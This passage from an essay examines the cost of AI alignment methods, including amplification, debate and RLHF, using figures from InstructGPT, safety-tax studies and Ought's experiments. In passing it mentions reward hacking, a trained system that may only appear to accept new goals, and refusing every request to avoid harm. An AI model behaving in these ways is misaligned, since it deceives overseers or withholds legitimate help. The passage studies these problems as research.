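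If each assistant in the chain cost a tenth as much to train as the agent whose work it helps to judge, a long chain would add about 11 per cent to the cost of the final agent. If each cost half as much, the chain would nearly double that cost. Leike and colleagues gave no such figures, but they suggested training the agents together or using copies of one model for several roles, either of which could reduce the expense.

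A laboratory could economise only so far. The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the work, because the next agent may change any neglected aspect in an undesirable way. For the chemical plant, an assistant that checks the calculations cannot replace one that checks the assumptions. People also have to keep giving feedback while the agent trains, to correct the kind of reward hacking that appeared in the Atari games. Leike and colleagues did not know whether people could provide enough feedback within a realistic budget.

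### The verdicts of 2020

In May 2020 Hubinger assessed all three schemes for training and performance. He did not assess the plain versions. He added methods for detecting deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and these would increase the cost. His answers were mostly conditions:

| Scheme | A leading team could afford the training if | The product could do the work if |
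|---|---|---|
| Amplification by imitation | The valuable tasks are mostly intellectual, and models can pass the safety inspection | People can split every hard task into easier ones |
| Recursive reward modelling | Reward modelling can efficiently train one general model for many poorly defined tasks | The chain of assisted people and models is capable enough, and the models do not compete for control of the result |
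| Debate | The game can train a strong model from few human verdicts, or a model of the judge can replace most of them | Some of debate's theoretical power survives in practice |

Hubinger thought it likely that a system trained to imitate human language could be competitive at general decision-making, though not at fine motor control. Recursive reward modelling had the advantage that people only have to judge the work, not demonstrate it. For debate, he was somewhat encouraged by systems that had learned Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft by playing against themselves. But software can score those games, whereas a debate needs a human judge, which greatly reduces the data a laboratory can collect.

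Hubinger also cited a proof about debates in which each side can question earlier copies of its opponent. In theory, such debates can settle problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. The proof assumes arbitrarily strong debaters, and he warned that the difference might be very small in practice. He did not reject any of the three schemes as too expensive.

Kokotajlo had been less favourable two months earlier. He considered amplification "decently date-competitive but not as cost-competitive or performance-competitive". He called his ratings "mere hot takes" and gave no calculation for the amplification rating. He also thought neither weakness would matter much if the first sufficiently capable AI improved very quickly, since the project that owned it could attract enough investment to pay for amplification.

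Kokotajlo also rated value learning, by which he meant taking the most advanced AI systems and training them to have human values. He considered it fairly cost-competitive and very performance-competitive, but slow to get right. RLHF is a similar but less ambitious approach, since it adjusts an already capable model towards human preferences. His ratings therefore fit what companies competing on price and quality later chose, except that RLHF was ready early.

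### The dilemma for prosaic alignment

Prosaic alignment means aligning AI systems built with existing methods, without waiting for a deeper understanding of intelligence. Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019) gave a general reason to expect systems aligned this way to fall behind others. He conjectured that the most advanced AI would come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives on the best data or in the best environments, and that a system lacking any of these would be at a major disadvantage.

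A laboratory that wants to use debate then has two options. It can train a model from scratch to win debates, but this is uncompetitive because the model won't learn what the best objectives and environments would have taught it. Or it can train the most capable system it can and then retrain it to debate. This avoids the loss of capability but may be unsafe, because by then the system may have goals of its own and may only appear to accept the new ones. Kokotajlo thought the argument applied to both expense and delay, but worried more about delay.

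One commenter replied that schemes like debate and amplification depended on the success of language modelling, and that it would probably succeed. Language might contain enough structure for a system to learn all the high-level thinking people want from it. Skills that can't be learned from language, such as fine physical control, might not matter if the first very advanced system's main job is to help build the next one. In that case, the best training objective and the safe one would be largely the same.

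Another commenter doubted that predicting text would be enough, but did not think the schemes depended on it, because a laboratory could train a capable agent and a question-answering system together, so that the question-answering system always had the agent's knowledge. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. The commenter said this was an empirical question and guessed that it would have been, given careful training. A third participant said the conjecture might be unnecessary, because a scheme that keeps a person in the training loop is uncompetitive whatever its objective if this slows it down too much.

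Kokotajlo then softened his claim, accepting that the dilemma would not arise if text prediction reliably produced systems that were not agents. In a later update he wrote that this had probably turned out true enough in practice and that he had been too doubtful.

The dilemma also does little to explain why laboratories chose RLHF over debate. Ouyang and colleagues took a pretrained language model and retrained it, which is the second of Kokotajlo's plans. A laboratory could have started debate or amplification from the same model and benefited equally from its pretraining. Any difference in competitiveness has to come from the later stages, where debate and amplification need more labour and more model calls for each training example.

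### What a laboratory could have checked

Some of the designers' claims followed from how the schemes work and needed no experiment, such as the claim that a released model makes one call when it answers without a debate or a team of copies. The extra computing in training was easy to test on small problems, and Christiano and colleagues had measured it by 2018.

Laboratories could have measured the human labour without any capable AI. Irving and colleagues proposed debates between people, and built a website where two players argue over whether a picture hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. If each debate took three people half an hour, at wages of 50 dollars an hour, 200 debates would cost 15,000 dollars. They would have shown how long judges take to reach a verdict and how often they get it right, though not what training a large model requires.

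Joint training was partly testable too. The commenter who proposed it asked whether a model that plays StarCraft and answers questions has to be much larger than one that only plays, and whether it takes much longer to train. DeepMind had an agent suitable for this test in 2019. The result might not have carried over to language models, but it would have been better evidence than either side's intuition.

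The loss of capability from training by debate was much harder to test, and testing had to wait for models that could argue in ordinary language. The benefit of such methods stayed uncertain for years afterwards. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still included a plan for two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, while *Human-AI Complementarity* described the results of AI-assisted oversight as "promising but mixed".

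Christiano's own test was the hardest to apply because it concerns how the share of resources spent on alignment changes as systems become more powerful. Measuring one model gives that share at only one size. A laboratory could have compared several small models, but it would have had to assume that the trend continued for larger ones.

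## The measured cost of RLHF

OpenAI has published figures for what RLHF cost it on a commercial language model. They show how much one laboratory was willing to spend on an alignment method, which can be compared with the cost of the schemes that laboratories left unused. Most of them come from the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues that introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback.

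### Computing and lost skills

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. OpenAI had used 3,640 of these units to train GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For that model the imitation step took 4.9 units and reinforcement learning took 60. Together they added

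$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3{,}640} \approx 1.8\%$$

to the computing already spent. Even a method that needed ten times as much computing at this stage would have added only about 18 per cent.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. One possible remedy for this performance tax was a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but on a small model even a penalty 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the scores. It worked better to mix in some of the text that GPT-3 had originally learned from, at a rate of eight pieces for every answer that the model wrote during training. The largest model's scores, with a few worked examples in each prompt, were:

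| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning alone | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the added text brought it back only to 15.2. Most of the decline came before reinforcement learning, since a model that had only gone through the imitation step scored 15.8.

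Adding the text doubled the training time, so it probably accounted for roughly half of the 60 units. OpenAI had replaced most of a performance tax, which customers might have noticed, with a development tax of less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

Training time did limit how far OpenAI went. In preliminary experiments, people gave higher ratings to models trained with 32 pieces of original text per answer, but training took several times as long, so OpenAI compromised on eight. If computing grew in proportion, the better version of the largest model would have needed about 150 units, or 4 per cent of GPT-3's total. OpenAI therefore gave up some quality to save a fairly small amount of computing. But it was adjusting a setting within a method it had already chosen, and a laboratory can save computing like this on any method.

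Ouyang and colleagues concluded from the repair that, in general, "[a]ny technique with a high tax might not see adoption," and they presented RLHF as having a low tax. They knew OpenAI well, but their warning was a forecast, and they did not name any technique that the company had rejected because of its tax.

### What customers gained

The test scores don't measure most of what OpenAI was selling. On customers' prompts, the contractors who rated answers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The computing needed to write a word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model used less than 1 per cent as much.

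Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The result also changed little on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, although these should have favoured the older model. Jan Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to an untuned model of similar size, and probably would have done so even if OpenAI had used much more computing for the untuned model's answers. RLHF therefore had a large negative performance tax for these uses.

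The drop in test scores mattered less because customers mostly used the models for tasks other than those tested. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the prompts, and classification and question answering about 18 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment would serve OpenAI's customers more cheaply than training larger models.

For customers, alignment mainly meant that the model was willing to follow instructions. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and left refusals for later work. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested hiding food in clothing and switching bar codes. It also wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic.

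InstructGPT easily passes the test for adoption in the earlier section on theory, because the commercial gain was large and the cost was small. A laboratory would have adopted RLHF whether it cared only about cost or only about sales, so InstructGPT is poor evidence of which mattered more.

### Labour and delay

The computing figures exclude the cost of human labour. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To use their time efficiently, it had each contractor rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each set, although two contractors agreed only about 73 per cent of the time.

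Leike made what he called a rough guess that the total cost of developing InstructGPT, including software and managing contractors, was between 5 and 20 per cent of GPT-3's. The final training runs cost at most 1.8 per cent as much as GPT-3, even if computing was GPT-3's only expense. Other work therefore made up at least 64 per cent of InstructGPT's cost at his lowest estimate, and at least 91 per cent at his highest.

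RLHF also took time, because most of its steps need some repetition and debugging. Leike estimated that the first pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months. When he wrote, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. He warned that the process might not stay this fast, since future models would need AI-assisted evaluation and laboratories were still building the tools for it.

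Nine months is a long delay in a competitive market, but OpenAI could still earn money during that time while improving its product in stages. Customers could already pay to use GPT-3, and they later had access to a version of InstructGPT trained only on the contractors' example answers. A laboratory that refused to release any model until it was aligned would have lost nine months of sales.

The order of these releases fits the cost explanation, since imitation took only about a twelfth of the computing that reinforcement learning did. But OpenAI needed to do imitation first regardless of cost, because reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned to imitate.

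A scheme that replaced the RLHF stage could therefore add a few per cent to the computing, employ several dozen people and take most of a year without exceeding what OpenAI had already accepted for RLHF. This comparison is fair only if the scheme promised a similar commercial gain.

### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Anthropic's researchers first measured the tax for a method much simpler than RLHF, a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes tests of this prompt on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models noticeably worse and the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, a test of predicting missing words, it imposed a small tax at every size,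 but changing the format of the questions had a much larger effect. The researchers cautioned that more intensive methods might still carry a significant tax.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of the same sizes, using about 162,000 comparisons collected separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The small models did much worse on general language tests afterwards, which Bai and colleagues called severe "alignment taxes". The two largest models scored higher than before without worked examples and about the same with them. RLHF also made larger models that had already trained on Python better at programming, even though the feedback contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues thought this was because the models had become better at following instructions, and they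 saw little reason to release a model without alignment training.

They noted that the comparison may have been flawed because the contractors had judged answers written mostly by the largest models, so the smaller models were learning from examples they could not produce themselves. Some of the small models' alignment tax may have come from this unsuitable data.

OpenAI's results do not fit the same pattern, so size alone evidently does not prevent a model from losing points. Before Ouyang and colleagues mixed in the original text, the model with 175 billion parameters lost more points from reinforcement learning than the one with 1.3 billion on all four tests in the table above. Anthropic's tests, on which its large models improved, also included one of those four, HellaSwag. The two laboratories used different data, and only OpenAI began with an imitation step.

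Training a model to be harmless can also make it less helpful. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on harmlessness, the models scored much worse than chance on helpfulness, and those trained only on helpfulness scored much worse than chance on harmlessness. A model can avoid harm by refusing every request, but it is then useless. The conflict was milder in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

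### Recent models

Outsiders can rarely measure what RLHF does to current commercial models. They can compare a company's pretrained model with its finished one, but the finished model has had other training too. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, faced this problem with Meta's models. Meta combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on formats, and it does not release the versions in between. A drop in scores between the pretrained and finished models may therefore come from any of these steps. The pretrained models also could not reliably follow the format of the study's main questions, so the comparison needed a different kind of test.

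Experiments on smaller open models are easier to control, and their results vary widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores for two models as their developers increased the strength of alignment from zero to a high setting:

| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 to 60.0 | 71.4 to 69.3 |
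| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 to 54.7 | 82.2 to 65.5 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 to 61.1 | 56.4 to 61.1 |

Its developers described the loss of reasoning ability as slight. That is fair for Llama but not for Qwen, which lost almost 17 points in mathematics, although both models became more truthful by similar amounts.

The largest measured losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three such models with about 32 billion parameters each and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They used 1,000 examples and went through them five times. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. Huang and colleagues then tested the models on mathematics and graduate-level science,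 and on 1,000 harmful requests. For the model s1.1-32B they found:

| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model performing worse than it had before its reasoning training. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, so a laboratory that counted only computing costs would have considered the method almost free.

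The gain in safety also varied by model. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science score by only one point, but it reduced the share of harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points in science and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

Huang and colleagues' experiment measures the damage that a crude version of safety training can do. They trained models to imitate fixed examples in a separate final stage, without any reward for reasoning. No company has to train its models this way. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which Huang and colleagues cite, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

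They suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because its safety examples came from a closely related model and so resembled its own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested that idea by rewriting safety examples in the style of the model being trained. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher than after ordinary training on a set of examples called DirectRefusal, and 21.2 per cent higher for another set, with no loss of safety. The model lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from its own writing. If that explanation is right, much of the loss comes from careless preparation of the data, and a laboratory can avoid it with some extra work before training.

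Researchers disagree about how much of the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable effect of safety training. It cites earlier work in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and in which the best remedy, merging the weights of several models, still left a small loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as whatever drop in a model's reasoning score follows safety training, so it can be zero. The second definition is better for testing the cost explanation because it leaves open whether a tax exists. But it compares a model with itself before safety training, and a laboratory deciding how to spend a fixed budget needs to know what the model would have scored if the same computing had gone to ordinary training.

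*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares two models trained with the same amount of computing. For one of them, the researchers replaced 5 per cent of the training data with data that rewarded beneficial behaviour. That model scored 76.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5 for the ordinary one. It also led by 71.0 to 66.2 in competition mathematics and by 30.5 to 23.4 in a difficult test of software engineering. There is no obvious reason why less ordinary training should improve programming by seven points, and chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gain. But the result gives no sign that the beneficial data reduced performance, and this comparison is closer to a laboratory's real choice than comparing a model with itself before safety training.

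The measured effect of preference and safety training on performance ranges from a clear gain to the loss of half a model's reasoning score. The large losses occurred with small models or simple training recipes, and several shrank when researchers improved the recipe. A scheme's first measured performance loss may therefore be a poor guide to the loss that would remain after a few years of engineering. Laboratories spent years refining RLHF, but amplification and debate have had much less of this kind of work.

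### Five years from paper to product

RLHF came into wide commercial use only around 2022, about five years after the central paper appeared in 2017, which suggests that low cost was not enough for adoption. Researchers kept working on the method in between, moving it from simulated robots and Atari games to the style of short texts in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues closely followed the procedure from those two language projects.

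The absolute cost of RLHF rose between 2017 and 2022. Teaching the robot to backflip in 2017 took about an hour of human comparisons, while InstructGPT took 40 contractors working on tens of thousands of prompts. A laboratory that found RLHF too expensive in 2017 would have found it much more expensive in 2022.

As models grew, the cost of RLHF probably fell relative to the cost of developing the model, since most of it did not depend on the model's size. For a model that cost a tenth as much to develop as GPT-3, Leike's range of 5 to 20 per cent would become 50 to 200 per cent. For a company whose revenue grows with the size of its models, RLHF became affordable partly because the rest of development became so much more expensive. This is the strongest argument that cost was a cause of the delay.

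But the models improved over the same period. There was no market for a simulated robot that does backflips, and games already provide a score. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could attempt almost any written task, although it often failed to do what the user wanted. RLHF could bring out abilities that GPT-3 already had. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little of it was code, yet the model learned to follow some instructions in other languages and to answer questions about programs. Ouyang and colleagues considered this generalization important because having people supervise every task would be too expensive. A better model therefore made each human judgement more useful, which lowered the cost of alignment and increased its benefit.

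Demand also changed once OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. It had customers who were struggling to get useful answers from the model, and the company learned from their prompts what to train for. Contractors had to write prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. Users of the product that RLHF helped create then supplied more of the data.

Model quality and demand fit the dates better than cost does. Three of the five years passed before GPT-3 existed, and the first pipeline took about nine months of the remaining two years. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Leike described a useful RLHF product that OpenAI had held back because of the expense. Quality, demand and relative cost all changed when large language models arrived, so no one can say exactly how much each contributed.

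An affordable alignment method can evidently go unused for five years if there is no model worth applying it to. Debate and amplification also needed capable language models, so their absence from the products of 2022 needs no special explanation. By 2026, though, laboratories had had such models for about six years.

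## Experiments with splitting questions: human labour, delay and lost quality

Amplification depends on splitting questions. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI and the non-profit research organisation Ought tested this on puzzles, programming problems, reviews and novels. The cost explanation would gain support if splitting produced good answers at a price no company would pay, but the price would hardly matter if the answers were poor however much labour went into them.

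### Puzzles that a program could split

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In each, the model received a set of facts and had to answer questions about them. In one, a rule assigned each of up to 64 items a different successor, and the model had to say which item came $k$ steps after a given one. In others, it had to find the shortest route through a network or the value of a variable that depended on other variables.

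The hand-written program that stood in for the human split the successor question roughly in half. To find the item 13 steps after $x$, it asked the model which item came six steps after $x$, asked which came six steps after that, and looked up the last step itself. If $\sigma$ is the rule and $\sigma^6$ means applying it six times, this is

$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x)))$$

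Four processes ran at the same time. The program and the model answered some questions together, and an imitator of the program learned from records of how it split them. The imitator and the model then answered many more questions as a team, and the model trained on the team's answers. The team first answered questions that took two or three steps, which needed no help from the model, then questions that took four to seven, and so on up to 63. The puzzles started with 8 items and grew whenever the model matched at least 85 per cent of the team's answers.

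The model learned all five puzzles in only slightly more training steps than one trained on correct answers, though each question took twice as much computing. It also needed far less expert input. The program answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, depending on the puzzle, while direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. No person took part, but at a minute per query or answer, a person would have needed 100 to 400 hours for amplification and more than 160,000 for direct training.

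Errors built up only a little from one level to the next, probably in part because the program could check some of the replies. In the route puzzle, it tested whether the proposed next stop was adjacent to the starting point, and gave no answer if the replies were inconsistent. An engineer asking about a relief valve will rarely have such a quick and certain test.

Neither cost nor poor answers were an obstacle in this experiment, but it left out the step most likely to fail, in which a person splits a real question.

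### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought wanted to know whether people could do what the program had done. It used the term factored cognition for solving a hard problem by dividing it into pieces that people can work on without knowing the rest. Ought (2018) described two web apps for experiments with this method. Mosaic organised the work as a tree of questions and answers, while Relay let participants divide the work however they liked.

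In the Relay trial, from September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each had ten minutes before passing notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, reported that the volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours of solo work should have been enough to solve at least 32.

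This comparison is somewhat unfair to the relays. The volunteers were spread unevenly across the problems, 15 of which got no more than five turns. One group's answer was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. Goldhaber and Evans thought that players might improve with practice, and concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient when working in relays on these problems.

But more time did not always help. The longest relay had 41 players, or almost seven hours of work, and still failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that no player found in their ten-minute turn. One participant recalled documents so long that reading them took his whole turn. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

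A laboratory could have paid for more of the repeated reading, but the undetected bug was a failure of quality that more ten-minute turns might not have fixed. Most of the relays never finished, so the trial does not show how many would have succeeded with a larger budget.

### Judges who never saw the text

In its early Mosaic experiments, Ought had people split a task and do the pieces. In March 2019 it began splitting the job of checking answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a completed sudoku, and there is little point in assembling an answer from small pieces if an expert can already give it. Comparing two answers also provides a reward for training a model, whereas an example of good work does not show how bad a near miss is. The amount of labour was another reason, because splitting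 any interesting task required "extremely large trees of work".

In the new experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about an album review but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who also had to choose between an honest answer and a misleading one.

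These trees also became very large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and did not reach an answer. Even at half an hour per assignment, that is less than 100 hours of work, so most of the delay probably came from waiting for people to take their turns. A laboratory using models as judges would avoid that wait. Ought's remedy was to have the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, as a debate follows a single line of argument.

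By October 2019 Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. Participants had developed tactics for album reviews that were unlikely to work elsewhere, and a single careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore decided to give each piece to several people and combine their verdicts, which multiplies the labour.

Ought (2020) tried this in a simpler experiment, using film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a true or false claim about it, and wrote a short argument for the claim using quotations and, in the longer version, subclaims. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be sound. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

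| What the judges saw | Judgements | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 826 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 344 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps with subclaims and quotations | 1,552 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought combined the judges' estimates using a rule with two adjustable settings and chose the best settings for each row after seeing the results. Judges who saw only the claim could do no better than guess, yet this procedure gave them an accuracy of 55 per cent. With two other settings, accuracy for the longer arguments was 59 and 55 per cent. The longer arguments took four and a half times as many judgements as the shorter ones, and Ought could not tell whether they gave better results.

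The mistakes suggest why extra labour achieved so little. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the looser settings and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. Judges also sometimes lacked context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested they were older, and one was a college graduate, but the opposing expert could not fit these scattered hints into a short quotation. Asking more judges about the same step would not have supplied the missing information.

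The main obstacle in these trials was therefore the quality of the answers, as the labour was not especially expensive. During the album-review trials, more than 60 participants worked a total of over 150 hours a week, which would cost more than 7,500 dollars a week at an assumed wage of 50 dollars an hour. Ought could fund work on that scale with donations, and OpenAI later hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

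Ought finished these experiments around the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, software to help people with forecasting and research. Its reasons concerned what it could learn from the experiments rather than their cost. Its staff had found the results brittle, and when a trial failed, they often could not tell whether the method was at fault or they had chosen an unsuitable task. Planning for a real product made it easier to choose tasks.

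A forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, reasonably argues that Ought's failure is not conclusive evidence against amplification, because amplification does not require pieces that people can finish quickly. A judge with a whole day could have read the full film review and noticed the college graduate. Christiano and colleagues required only that a team of copies do somewhat better than one copy, and suggested that even a 10 per cent improvement from ten copies would be enough to learn from.

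Longer steps would make expense a more serious problem, though. The simplest of the 2018 puzzles took 6,000 queries. If an expert spent eight hours on each of that many queries, the work would take 48,000 hours and cost 2.4 million dollars at the same assumed wage. A large laboratory could pay that, but it would be a substantial expense, and Ought's trials don't show how good the answers would be.

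### Models in place of people

Ought had already tried to automate the splitting in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its system divided questions into simpler ones, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. Ought reported that it correctly answered about 30 per cent of questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. For questions that needed a numerical estimate, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, the model's steps matched a person's only 15 per cent of the time. GPT-2 cost less than human labour, but it was not yet good enough at splitting questions.

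Two years later OpenAI used GPT-3 for most of the work in a much larger trial. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the model to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. A simple program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. For context, it also received as many of its earlier summaries as would fit.

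Labellers wrote summaries of individual pieces or chose the better of two that the model had written. Wu and colleagues then trained the model with the usual steps of RLHF. Labellers took about two and a half minutes to read a passage of the original text and four to summarise it. They took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one piece. With the labour that went into 100,000 judgements and written summaries, OpenAI could have obtained summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. That implies at most about 26,000 hours of labour, or 1.3 million dollars at 50 dollars an hour, although Wu and colleagues reported neither figure.

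Splitting alone saved none of this time. Summarising all 200 passages of a book at six and a half minutes each would have taken people almost 22 hours, longer than reading and summarising the book in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues considered it "prohibitively expensive" to have people produce all the lower-level summaries. They saved time by having the model write them, so that a labeller could work on a later stage without doing the earlier ones. Cheap AI labour had already removed most of the expense in 2021.

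The summaries were still disappointing. Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which it had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15 per cent scored 5, but their average rating was well below that of the human summaries. The model did beat earlier automatic methods on a separate collection of books.

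Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the individual pieces, because errors at each stage carried over into the next. Many of them read like lists of events. The model also misread passages whose meaning depended on something outside them. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, and the model reported this as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble when an author builds up love or resentment through small details, since no single detail may be important enough to include in a chapter summary. The film-review judges had the same difficulty with evidence scattered through a text.

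Some of the lost quality may have come from saving money or effort. Wu and colleagues did little tuning of the largest model because of the computing cost. They also had labellers compare each summary with the text the model had been given, which at later stages was other summaries. Letting the labellers consult the book might have stopped errors from accumulating, but it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' job harder. Another obstacle was that the model could read only a short stretch of text at once.

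More human feedback on the later stages did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on pieces from the whole book. The last large model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite having more data. Wu and colleagues could not explain why and did not rule out a bug. The evidence points mainly to poor quality, though a better-funded attempt might have improved it.

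Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang were the first two authors on both the book paper and the 2022 InstructGPT paper. OpenAI therefore knew how to combine splitting with RLHF when it trained InstructGPT, but did not need to. Contractors could probably judge the answers to most customers' requests in a few minutes without a tree of summaries. Splitting would have added work for that product even if it had been perfectly reliable.

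Language models can now take in a whole novel at once, which has removed one of the commercial reasons for splitting. A laboratory that wants a summary no longer has to cut the book into passages, and the model can use details from one chapter to interpret another. Wu and colleagues had considered training a single model to go straight from book to summary, as in distillation, but decided that making a model read that much text at once would add too much complexity. They also expected this approach to save little computing, since most of it went into reading the original passages.

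They have not made the result any easier for a person to check. Someone who wants to know whether a summary is faithful still has to spend 12 hours reading the novel or rely on assistance. Splitting remains useful for checking if the pieces preserve enough context, but both the film-review and the book experiments had trouble with this.

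## Experiments with debate: compute, training difficulty and accuracy

Most early experiments with debate tested reading comprehension using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Julian Michael, who worked on some of these studies, describes the usual design in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge has not read the story and sees only their arguments, which can include verified quotations. A judge who guesses between the two answers is right half the time. For comparison, the experiments also test a judge who hears from a single adviser, assigned to defend the right or wrong answer with equal probability. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and Michael treated it as a stand-in for RLHF.

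### Debates about hidden texts

The first experiments with debate had poor results. As *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that neither one nor two rounds of debate between people significantly improved judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with models as debaters, again with a judge who could not see the text. That same year, Zachary Kenton and another group had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic. The judges had the same information as the debaters, and the results were mixed.

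The hidden text may explain much of the difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of it comes from the quotations rather than better checking. Consultancy also looks worse than it should when advisers have to defend answers they would not have chosen. The engineer at the chemical plant can read the whole report, so the tests without hidden information are closer to her problem.

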